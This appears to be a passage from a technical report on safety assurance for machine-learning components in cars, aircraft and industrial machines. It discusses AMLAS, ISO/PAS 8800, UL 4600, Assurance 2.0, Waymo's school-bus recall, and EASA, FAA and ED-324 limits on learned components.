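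Local robustness also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If the detector misses the woman, a tool could prove that it misses her in every nearby image too. A proof of correct perception would need a formula that is true of exactly the images that contain a pedestrian, which is the missing specification. The ACAS Xu networks avoid this problem because they receive distances and angles instead of pictures. The proof assumes that those numbers are correct, so if they came from a camera and a trained detector, the team would still have to measure how often the detector is wrong.

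## What does a complete safety argument contain, and how can an assessor judge it?

A team that relies on its detector's measured performance also has to show that the measurements justify the claim that the car is safe. Engineers set out this reasoning and its evidence in an assurance case, which they usually draw as a tree. The top claim splits into smaller claims, and every branch ends in evidence such as a test report.

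### A case for the pedestrian detector

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for assuring learned components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a process for producing evidence during development and provides reusable patterns for the safety argument. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the safety requirements in AMLAS are always based on the model's performance and robustness.

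AMLAS has six stages. In the first, engineers fix the top claim and its context. For the pedestrian detector, the claim might be that it is safe enough to trigger emergency braking. The context makes this specific enough to check. It gives the software release, the camera, the operational design domain and the limit of 1 injury in 10 million hours. The other five stages supply the sub-claims. With the invented numbers from the earlier calculations, they could be:

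| Stage | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The car stays within its injury limit if the detector misses at most 1 critical encounter in 1,700 and causes at most 2 needless stops in a million hours | The derivation, traffic data on critical encounters, studies of how often drivers fail to brake |
| Data | The data sets cover the design domain, share no recordings and have accurate labels | Counts for each condition, a second team's labels for a sample |
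| Training | The team chose this model for its safety-related performance and can reproduce it | Training settings, results of the rejected models, reasons for the confidence threshold |
| Verification | The detector meets both limits on data that had no influence on training | 5,100 encounters without a miss, separate results for low sun, long recordings of roads without pedestrians |
| Deployment | The detector performs in the car as it did in the tests | Back-to-back tests, track tests with dummies, early field records |

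An assessor has to judge how the claims depend on each other. The 5,100 encounters support the verification claim only if they resemble encounters on the road, which is part of the data claim. The requirements claim may be the weakest because it depends on how often drivers fail to brake when the detector has missed someone, which an assessor can't determine from test images.

Even if every row is true, the detector can also miss the woman in the dark coat if the argument has separate branches for low sun, dark clothes and half-hidden people but none for all three at once.

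### A published example

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for a detector much like this one. SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. Its design domain is deliberately minimal, but the safety case is still large because AMLAS requires 34 items of evidence.

One of their lessons is that a simulator is particularly weak at providing negative examples, meaning scenes where the detector should find nobody. A simulated street contains only the objects somebody has modelled, so a low false-alarm rate there is poor evidence of how the detector will handle real shadows and advertisements.

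They also found that scores for object detectors are hard to interpret without training. Testers usually compare a detector's box with the marked one by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, and many require a score of at least 0.5. If two boxes around a person are the same size and one is shifted sideways by 40% of its width, the score is 0.6 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.43. Testers who require 0.5 would record both a miss and a false alarm, although the car would probably still have braked for the person.

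In the third lesson, Borg and colleagues say the whole team should agree on the formula used to rank candidate models, because it sets the trade-off between misses and false alarms. An assessor should ask for this formula early, since the choice of formula can decide a safety question that the written requirements leave out.

Borg and colleagues conclude that their evidence is sufficient for the learned component in SMIRK, but that conclusion applies to a simulated car. A manufacturer would need new evidence for most branches of the safety argument. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, add that AMLAS requires costly new kinds of evidence, relies largely on manual work and focuses on the period before release.

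### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, covers the same activities as AMLAS but gives more space to safety analysis and the period after release. It leaves the vehicle's hazard analysis to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or similar standards, so the detector's developers start with safety requirements that the vehicle's safety engineers assign them.

Developers handle memory faults under the adapted requirements of ISO 26262, and poor performance in low sun under the extended guidance from ISO 21448. That guidance includes a causal model, which helps them find the sources of the weakness, derive requirements and choose countermeasures. Evidence from both kinds of work supports one assurance argument for the AI system. The document also covers AI used as a safety mechanism, so a learned monitor needs an argument too.

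The life cycle is easiest to follow from a problem in the field. Suppose records from customers' cars show several late reactions to people in low sun:

1. The team estimates the risk and decides whether to restrict the function in the meantime.
2. In the safety analysis, engineers look for the cause and find few training images of half-hidden people against the sun.
3. They write a new requirement for the data set and link it to the safety requirement it serves.
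4. Developers collect the images, check them and retrain the network.
5. Testers verify the network on its own, then with the software around it, and then in the car.
6. The team revises the assurance argument, and somebody with the authority to do so approves the new version before it goes into any car.

ISO gives no figure for acceptable risk at any of these steps and prescribes no fixed list of techniques, because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly. Two manufacturers could therefore both follow the document but use different risk limits and amounts of testing, so the assessor has to decide whether each argument is good enough.

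A team needs both quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and ISO's clause on assurance arguments deals with them together. In the claim "at most 1 miss in 1,700 encounters, with 95% confidence", the confidence figure is valid only if the encounters were representative, the labels were correct and the number of attempts was limited. The team has to argue for each of these in words. In the argument templates of Dong and colleagues, the claim is a failure probability, supported mainly by an argument about how rigorously the assessors carried out the four steps of the estimate. The team still needs the number, because careful data collection doesn't show how often the detector misses people.

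The document is provisional, and ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, 14 months after publication. The committee first considered splitting it into new provisional specifications, but abandoned one of them, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, in March. On 7 October it registered two projects for full International Standards: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Later parts are to refine the requirements for particular methods such as machine learning.

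The draft scope of both parts refers to "AI errors" and drops the three classes in the 2024 text. That might make some disputes over classification less important, but it is too early in the projects to tell. The German standards body DIN also lists two planned reports that began in June 2026, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Until the new standards appear, teams have to work from the 2024 text.

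### One feature under three standards

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm apply all three car standards to a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned perception component helps determine whether the car is on a suitable road. In the hazardous scenario, the car is on an ordinary road close to a motorway, the component mistakes the road for the motorway, and the driver accepts the offer of hands-off driving. The car then leaves its lane and hits something.

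Under ISO 26262, they rate the possible injuries as severe, the exposure as low and the situation as normally controllable. The standard's table assigns this combination QM, or ordinary quality control, but would assign ASIL A if the exposure were one class higher. They also reason that the driver is responsible for using the feature only on suitable roads.

ISO 21448 leads to a different result from the same ratings, because its first screening ignores exposure and the hazard therefore stays in the analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high and add a requirement that the car use several kinds of sensor to confirm where it is. They then use ISO/PAS 8800 to derive nine requirements for the AI system. For example:

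- It must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with at most one false classification in ten hours.
- Its accuracy must fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is wrong by up to five metres.
- Its accuracy may differ by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between dry and wet roads.
- If its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds.

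The example is a good reason not to treat a QM rating as proof that a component is harmless. A team could make the same mistake with the pedestrian detector if it reasons that the driver is responsible for braking anyway.

The numbers are less convincing. The requirement calls for 99% accuracy and at most one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, the car makes 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 false ones. Even one false classification in ten hours is one every 1,000 kilometres at 100 km/h. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest a target of at most one undesired event in a million kilometres. At that rate, the car would meet the target only if no more than 1 in 1,000 false classifications led to such an event, and they offer no evidence for that.

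Another requirement makes the car slow to 10 km/h or less if its estimated position drifts by more than three metres in 30 seconds. Slowing that much on a motorway could cause the kind of rear-end collision that the braking-system team worries about. Abbaspour and colleagues call the list a proof of concept and propose that testers measure the resulting risk and tighten the requirements until the feature meets its target. An assessor should expect to see the results of that step, since the list alone shows only that a team has followed the procedure.

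### Indicators that an assumption has failed

UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, also requires a safety argument. It covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it excludes the emergency braking system, but its method would suit the detector. UL 4600 centres the assessment on a safety case for the whole vehicle and lists many topics that the case must address. Like ISO/PAS 8800, it leaves the choice of technology and the level of acceptable risk to the manufacturer.

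Its most useful addition is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. The detector's safety argument is based on a rate of one critical encounter every ten hours. If cars on the road record one every five hours, the expected injury rate from missed pedestrians has doubled, even though the detector is no worse and perhaps nobody has been hurt yet.

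Such an indicator gives a warning much sooner than injury records do. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive an hour a day would have about 100 critical encounters daily at the assumed rate, so a doubling would be obvious within a week. At the permitted rate of 1 injury in 10 million hours, the same fleet would have one injury in 27 years.

ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for field data and periodic re-evaluation of the argument. It differs from UL 4600 mainly in emphasis, since UL 4600 ties each measurement to the claim it could refute. A manufacturer that counts only crashes can conclude that its cars have been safe so far, but it won't notice that drivers have started to brake later because they trust the system.

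Indicators can't cover assumptions that nobody wrote down, and a count of encounters based on the detector's output will leave out the pedestrians the detector missed.

### The case against assurance cases

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for it in the preceding years. The Nimrod Review (Haddon-Cave, 2009) concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger from fuel leaking near a hot-air duct. The people who prepared this one assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. They left a large share of the hazards open or unclassified, and the customer accepted the work as complete.

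Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases in general as too long, too obscure and too often produced by outside consultants to satisfy a rule. He proposed keeping them but renaming them "risk cases", making them short and giving the people who operate the equipment more input.

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, objected more broadly in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias. They tend to look for evidence that it is safe and to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. She recommends that engineers instead look for ways the system could be unsafe. She also found little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents.

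The objection is especially strong for a learned component, because the team can choose among so many measurements. A team that wants to show its detector works in low sun can define "low" as below 15 degrees or below 8. It can leave out images that the annotators found ambiguous, and attribute a miss to a labelling error. Each choice may be defensible, but together they can make a poor result look good.

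Leveson's alternative is compatible with an assurance case. ISO/PAS 8800 includes an example of STPA in an annex, and a team can use the hazards it finds as the starting point for its claims. The analysis shows what could go wrong, but somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and give reasons. The more important choice is therefore whether to write the argument during the analysis or afterwards to defend the result. Chen and colleagues observe that teams have often prepared safety cases as a final step, and that some use diagrams to record decisions they have already made.

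### Searching for defeaters

Assurance 2.0, a method from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is partly an answer to confirmation bias. It makes counterarguments, called defeaters, part of the case. The team has to refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The method also limits the argument to five kinds of step, which makes it easier to find the places where a step could fail. For the detector, they might look like this:

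| Step | Use in the detector's case | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion makes a claim specific | "Safe enough" becomes "at most 1 miss in 1,700 encounters" | Drivers who trust the system brake less often than the calculation assumes |
| Substitution replaces a claim with a more useful one | Results from test encounters stand in for results on the road | Testers drove only in summer |
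| Decomposition splits a claim | Each lighting condition gets its own limit | No branch covers half-hidden people in low sun |
| Calculation derives a number | 5,100 clean encounters support the limit | The encounters come from 170 trips and are not independent |
| Evidence incorporation adds test results | The test report shows no misses | The annotators overlooked the same people as the detector |

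An assessor can use such a table without being an expert in neural networks. For each row, the assessor first asks whether the team has looked for the defeater, then what it found. If the team responds to the last row by saying that the annotators were careful, the assessor can ask for a few hundred of the images and have someone else label them.

Bloomfield and Rushby aim for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible new information would change the verdict. That seems too much to expect for the pedestrian detector, because the team knows that its cars will meet situations nobody has logged, so new information could always change the estimate. The team can reasonably hope only for a claim that already includes this uncertainty.

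In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve applied Assurance 2.0 to self-driving vehicles. To make it harder to leave out part of the argument, their template divides development into three phases: requirements, verification and validation, and the period after release. It breaks down each phase by six factors borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Under "people" in the verification and validation phase, for example, a team might have to show that the annotators were competent.

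Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Assurance 2.0 is still weak at handling defeaters and confirmation bias in practice. A team can use their template as a prompt to consider the annotators, but won't learn from it that those annotators overlooked people in dark coats. Chen and colleagues also provide spreadsheets that software can turn into the diagrams. This saves work when the design changes, but it also makes it easier to fill in every box without thinking about the argument, which was Haddon-Cave's complaint.

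The other common response to confirmation bias is independent assessment, which UL 4600 requires. An outsider has less reason to want the case to succeed. But according to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ, the independent adviser for the Nimrod, supported signing off the safety case without having read BAE's reports. Independence helps only if assessors have the time, the data and the authority to reject a case. For the detector, they should also choose some of the tests themselves, because otherwise they see only evidence about the problems the team chose to look for.

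### The school-bus recall

Driverless taxis in the United States have since tested how field monitoring, outside scrutiny and the law deal with a performance shortfall. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation in October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that, with the fleet driving about two million miles a week, earlier incidents were likely.

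Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. Waymo says the features, which predate the release, had not caused this behaviour before.

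No part had broken, and a car that stopped for the bus had presumably detected it. An engineer could call the problem an insufficiency of specification, because one rule wrongly took priority over another, or a systematic fault, because the August release introduced it. Waymo did not say whether the prediction method is a trained model, but the case is still relevant to learned components because an update to one part undermined a safety claim about another part that nobody had changed.

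Waymo's monitoring found an incident on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, a company committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. Every affected car had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known incident. An indicator tied to the claim "the car stays stopped until the bus retracts its arm" might have shortened that time, though Waymo's existing monitoring evidently detected the problem.

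On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles after reviewing how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The report lists 12 police citations and no collisions. It gives the share of vehicles with the defect as 100%, because all of them ran the same software.

Under US law, a vehicle can have a defect even if no part is broken. The federal vehicle safety statute defines a defect as including "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". A manufacturer must conduct a recall if it decides that a defect is related to safety, which the statute ties to unreasonable risk. In a 1975 case about truck wheels made for General Motors, a federal appeals court held that the government can establish a defect from a product's performance record alone, without identifying an engineering failure. The distinction between faults and insufficiencies therefore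 matters much less to a US regulator than to a safety engineer.

For example, NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) the day after the Safety Board's decision. The agency called the driving behaviour an "alleged defect" and demanded Waymo's safety metrics, test results and explanation of the causes, with fines of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to respond. It also asked how often each car had met a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn the 12 citations into a rate. But Waymo conducted the recall voluntarily, so no court had to decide whether the behaviour was a defect.

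Waymo maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). That may be true. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If that means 3,000, the 12 citations amount to about one per 1,800 encounters, although cameras and police officers will have missed some violations. A good average was not enough, because the incidents had a common cause that Waymo could correct.

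Incidents continued after the correction. The Austin school district had recorded 23 by late January 2026, some of them after the recall, and asked Waymo to stop operating at the times pupils use the buses. The National Transportation Safety Board describes one of the later incidents in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus.

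The remote assistant was another way for the same claim to fail. In Assurance 2.0 terms, Waymo had refuted one defeater but left another. NHTSA had asked about the role of remote assistance in its request of 3 December, 40 days before the incident, which supports the case for independent scrutiny, although asking was not enough to prevent the incident.

Waymo filed further recalls over driving behaviour in 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that could slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road without stopping, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers driving at speed through freeway construction zones.

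On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the school-bus correction was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is about 20 weeks of school, excluding the summer holidays. At 3,000 encounters a week, the rule of three would put the citation rate below about 1 in 20,000 encounters, if schools and police were still looking for violations as closely as before.

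## How much safety responsibility do aviation and industrial rules allow a learned component?

A car manufacturer may let a trained detector trigger the brakes if the manufacturer can argue that the result is safe. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 sets an integrity level above which a team may not use learned components. Aviation committees are drafting such a limit, and the main industrial standard advises against at least one use of AI at most of its integrity levels.

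### The 2021 statement of concerns

In 2019 the engineering association SAE International and the European aviation standards body EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI. The committee's first document, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), assesses whether the standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems are compatible with machine learning.

DO-178C and related standards have the same trouble with learned components as ISO 26262, because the design comes from data, and nobody can directly understand a complex model or trace its low-level design to requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, summarises this gap.

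According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, the 2021 document concluded that traditional methods are not enough on their own. The committee therefore left the old standards in place and began writing an additional one, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

### What the draft covers

ED-324 centres on the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. In Pai's example of a camera that detects No Entry signs on taxiways, the constituent would be the network, the code that prepares its images and probably the rule that confirms a sign after six detections. A constituent may contain several pieces of software and hardware, or be part of one piece.

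Safety engineers can assign requirements to the machine-learning constituent as they would to any other part of the aircraft. Developers then collect data, train a model and verify it before they build the version that will fly. DO-178C applies unchanged to that version's software, and DO-254 to its hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that neither standard can provide a way to check that the installed model behaves like the trained one. Engineers have to compare the two models after combining the software and hardware.

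Draft 7, which SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025, covers only models that developers train by supervised learning, from examples with known answers, and freeze before use. It applies only up to DAL C, the level for functions whose failure would have "major" effects, and to the equivalent levels for air traffic control equipment. Applicants can't use it for functions that the hazard assessment places at DAL A or B.

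The committee describes the ceiling as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. It doesn't derive the limit from test evidence, but the rule of three suggests that level C is a sensible place for it. The table combines the probabilities that aviation guidance allows with an invented fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year:

| Effect of failure | DAL | Allowed per flight hour | Failure-free flying needed | Time for the fleet | In the draft's scope? |
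|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 hours | 4 days | Yes |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 hours | 1 year | Yes |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million hours | 100 years | No |
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion hours | 10,000 years | No |

A manufacturer could directly test whether a component meets the failure probability for level C, but not the one for level B. Aviation guidance doesn't apply these probabilities to software, so the comparison matters only to someone who agrees with Pai and with Kläs and colleagues that a learned component has a failure probability.

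The ceiling may exclude fewer uses of learned components than it seems to. ARP4754, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, in some cases lets engineers build a function whose failure would be catastrophic from two independent parts, one at level A and one at level C. A learned runway detector could then be the level C part, working beside a conventional level A channel that carries most of the responsibility. The final text of ED-324 may not permit this, because the committee says the draft also limits the techniques for integrating learned components.

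### Error thresholds and a yes-or-no verdict

The committee says that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". On the same slide, it says that a deployed model is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It treats only the supporting hardware as failing at random.

The two statements are compatible if they apply at different times. During development, the team sets a threshold, such as a miss rate of at most 10% per image, and tests whether the model meets it. A model that passes counts as correct, even though it will still miss some signs. "Correct" then means "within the limit", whereas for conventional software it means meeting the requirements for every input.

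The verdict therefore depends partly on chance. A network whose true miss rate is exactly 10% will pass a test with a 10% limit about half the time, so the same software could count as correct with one set of test images and incorrect with another. Pai reduces this effect by leaving a margin between the test limit and the error rate he can tolerate.

Whether the model is acceptable also depends on where the aircraft flies. If an airline flies mainly to an airport where snow covers the signs, even a "correct" model could have an unacceptable miss rate.

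The committee allows a qualified model to have open problem reports, which in conventional projects record known shortcomings that remain at approval. Reports on patterns of error, such as a tendency to miss faded signs, could be useful as warnings to airlines. Reports on single errors make no sense, because a network at the 10% limit would miss about 2,640 of the 26,393 test samples that Pai requires.

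The larger difficulty is in the aircraft's safety assessment. If a deployed model is considered correct, engineers have no failure rate to enter for it in the fault tree, even though a model at Pai's limit fails to confirm one sign in 5,000. The committee does require performance to be specified at system level, so the failure rate is still accounted for, but someone has to show that it is low enough, as Pai tries to do.

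The committee's documents don't fully agree about the nature of a trained model. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page for its half of the committee, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, which is a poor description of a frozen network.

### A delayed standard

By August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and had opened a public consultation. It planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* gave a later publication date, the third quarter of 2026. In late October EUROCAE still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The ceiling and the wording about correctness could therefore still change.

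EUROCAE plans to publish supporting documents in June 2027 on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A second issue of ED-324 is to cover more kinds of machine learning.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA has developed its own guidance in parallel. Its main concept is learning assurance, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as development assurance extended to data and training. The applicant must show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. The component must also perform well enough on new data and withstand small disturbances. Like ED-324, learning assurance sets requirements for both the process (correcting errors) and the result (reaching a level of performance).

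Some of EASA's objectives are straightforward to check. For example, applicants have to test the model on independent data, document how they produced each version and show that converting the model for the aircraft's computer has not made it worse. Another objective is to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, which is much harder because current bounds are inconclusive for deep networks.

EASA also wants the model's measured performance to feed into the safety assessment. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions for regulators to ask applicants, including how the evidence is linked to that assessment. For the sign detector, a good answer would trace the permitted miss rate to the consequences of a missing alert. Reporting 98% accuracy would not answer the question, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether the aircraft is safe enough. However,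 Pai's objection that EASA doesn't explain how to derive such a requirement still applies.

None of this guidance is binding yet. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for general specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA wrote it in response to the EU's AI Act and intends it to maintain the current level of safety. The comment period closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

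EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. Earlier issues covered AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). The new issue adds Level 3, or advanced automation, where the responsible person may be elsewhere or not involved during the operation (EASA, 2026). It also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge.

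These levels describe how much authority the AI has. They are separate from the DAL, which depends on how severe a failure would be. A network that only advises can still be critical. If it guides a pilot towards a dark runway that has no radio landing aid, the pilot may have little to check its guidance against. EASA therefore warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

EASA also limits how critical a learned component can be. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its statement that it will at first accept no AI constituents that contain level A or B items. EASA doesn't lower the required assurance level merely because the learned component is a small part of a larger system. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA confirms that the limit on criticality applies for now and that it doesn't permit safety-related systems to learn in service.

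The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would go further. It tells Halldale that "black box" systems, whose decision-making nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for aircraft and air traffic control. Taken literally, that would exclude the sign detector however well it performed.

### The American approach

The FAA has no comparable set of proposed rules. It prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general guidance. An applicant with a novel design can ask for an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and the applicant agree on how to show that the design complies with existing regulations.

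Bezzecchi and colleagues compare the two agencies at length. The main differences are:

| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | General guidance, then approvals | Individual projects, then general guidance |
| Route for early applicants | Special conditions and review items for each project | Issue papers |
| Main emphasis | How the team trained and verified the model, along with its performance | Measured properties of the finished model |
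| Limit at first | No items at level A or B | Start with low-criticality functions, such as advice at level D |

Both agencies want to start with frozen models. The FAA also sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as lower-risk ways to gain experience.

The FAA focuses on the finished model and thinks the draft of ED-324 puts too much emphasis on development processes. The agency expects applicants to write requirements for six properties of the model and to show that the deployed system meets them. The properties include how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones, how large its error is likely to be in use, how sensitive it is to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

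This position is unusual for an agency that accepts DO-178C, under which confidence in software comes largely from the development process. But it is consistent. Reviewers can't trace a network's parameters to requirements, so the FAA asks for direct evidence about the network's behaviour. That evidence is also limited, as the table of flight hours shows, and for more critical functions neither a good process nor testing seems to be enough.

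### Has anyone certified a learned component?

The best-documented case is a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. Collins replaced a computationally intensive algorithm with a small neural network and submitted a description of the network, its training data and its test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence could satisfy its rules for several types of equipment.

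The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. Bad advice might waste fuel or put the aircraft in rougher air, so the function has little bearing on safety. An approved issue paper is also an agreement on a method, and Bezzecchi and colleagues don't report that any aircraft carries the network. The three of them, including Cofer, who works for Collins, still present the project as showing that developers can certify new machine-learning algorithms under existing processes.

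The project is more informative about certification procedures than about camera-based networks. The network replaces an existing algorithm, so Collins can presumably run that algorithm to get the right answer for any input and test the network on as many inputs as it wants. The hardest problems in assuring the pedestrian detector, which are the missing specification and the labelling of test images, therefore don't arise here. They would arise for a network that reads camera images, because nobody has an algorithm that gives the right answer for every photograph of a taxiway.

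In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's September 2026 paper still describes AI that assists aircrew as something the industry is exploring, and it names no approved system. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that AI supports airline operations but still faces certification obstacles in safety-critical roles. The highest level with a documented regulatory agreement is thus D, two levels below the lowest level the ceiling would exclude.

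Researchers have begun to work on the levels above it. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, develops a safety argument for a learned component at the highest level. It uses the Overarching Properties, a proposed alternative to detailed standards under which an applicant has to show three things:

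- Intent means that the written description of the system's behaviour is what its users need.
- Correctness means that the system behaves as described.
- Innocuity means that anything in the system beyond that description does no unacceptable harm.

The flexibility suits machine learning because the applicant can choose the evidence. But intent requires a description of what a runway looks like, which may be as hard to complete as a description of a pedestrian. Innocuity is difficult to show because nobody can identify which neurons in a network do something unwanted.

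### Industrial machines

Industrial standards set no limit on safety responsibility specifically for trained models. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 lists AI fault correction in its tables of techniques. It makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A team that still wants to use it at those higher levels has to justify the choice in its safety planning and get the assessor's agreement.

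That entry is about AI that helps a system predict or respond to faults, so it doesn't clearly apply to a network that recognises people. Lundteigen's view that the edition as a whole does not permit AI is more convincing than a reading based on the table alone, since whoever wrote the table can hardly have had modern image recognition in mind.

The IEC has been preparing a third edition of IEC 61508 for years, but the 2010 edition was still current in 2026. Detailed requirements for AI are to come instead from ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to ISO/IEC TR 5469. Specialists in AI and functional safety are writing it together. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part covers three situations: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects against an AI system, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions.

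The series was unfinished in spring 2026. Voting on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to an ISO/IEC listing. The documents will be technical specifications, which committees use for subjects not yet ready for a full International Standard.

European law will apply before industry has that standard to rely on. On 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, will replace the Machinery Directive. It allows machine learning in safety functions, but if a safety component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and uses machine learning, the manufacturer must involve a notified body in certifying it. Notified bodies are independent organisations that a government has authorised for such assessments. The same rule applies to machines with such a system built in.

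Suppose a factory uses a camera and a trained network to stop a robot arm when a worker comes near. This special rule clearly covers the network if it keeps learning in the factory. It is less clear whether the rule covers a network that the developers froze before delivery, because training shaped its behaviour but that behaviour no longer evolves. If the rule applies only to behaviour that is still evolving, it would not cover the frozen models that aviation caps at level C.

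The manufacturer might need the notified body anyway. Devices that detect people are on the regulation's second list of products, which manufacturers may assess themselves only if they follow European harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A standard written for light curtains would not cover a trained network.

For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the regulation also requires a control system that keeps them within a defined task and movement space. This system is a safety envelope, and a manufacturer can build it from conventional parts. It will stop the robot arm from leaving its cell but not from hitting a worker inside the cell.

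The integrity level also affects how much testing the network needs. Suppose a worker enters the cell once an hour, the arm would hit anyone the network misses, and the function needs SIL 2, with fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The network must then miss fewer than one entry in a million, and showing this takes about three million entries without a miss. A thousand cells working around the clock would record that many in about four months. That is possible, but a light curtain, which stops the arm when anything interrupts a beam, needs no such test. A learned component is easier to justify on a farm or a building site, where nobody can put a beam around the machine.

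### Is the aviation ceiling too strict?

The main argument for the ceiling is that regulators have almost no experience with learned components in flight. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), another report in the US transport department's repository, still finds it unclear how to certify such components with confidence. A mistake would also affect many aircraft at once, because every aircraft of a type would carry the same parameters.

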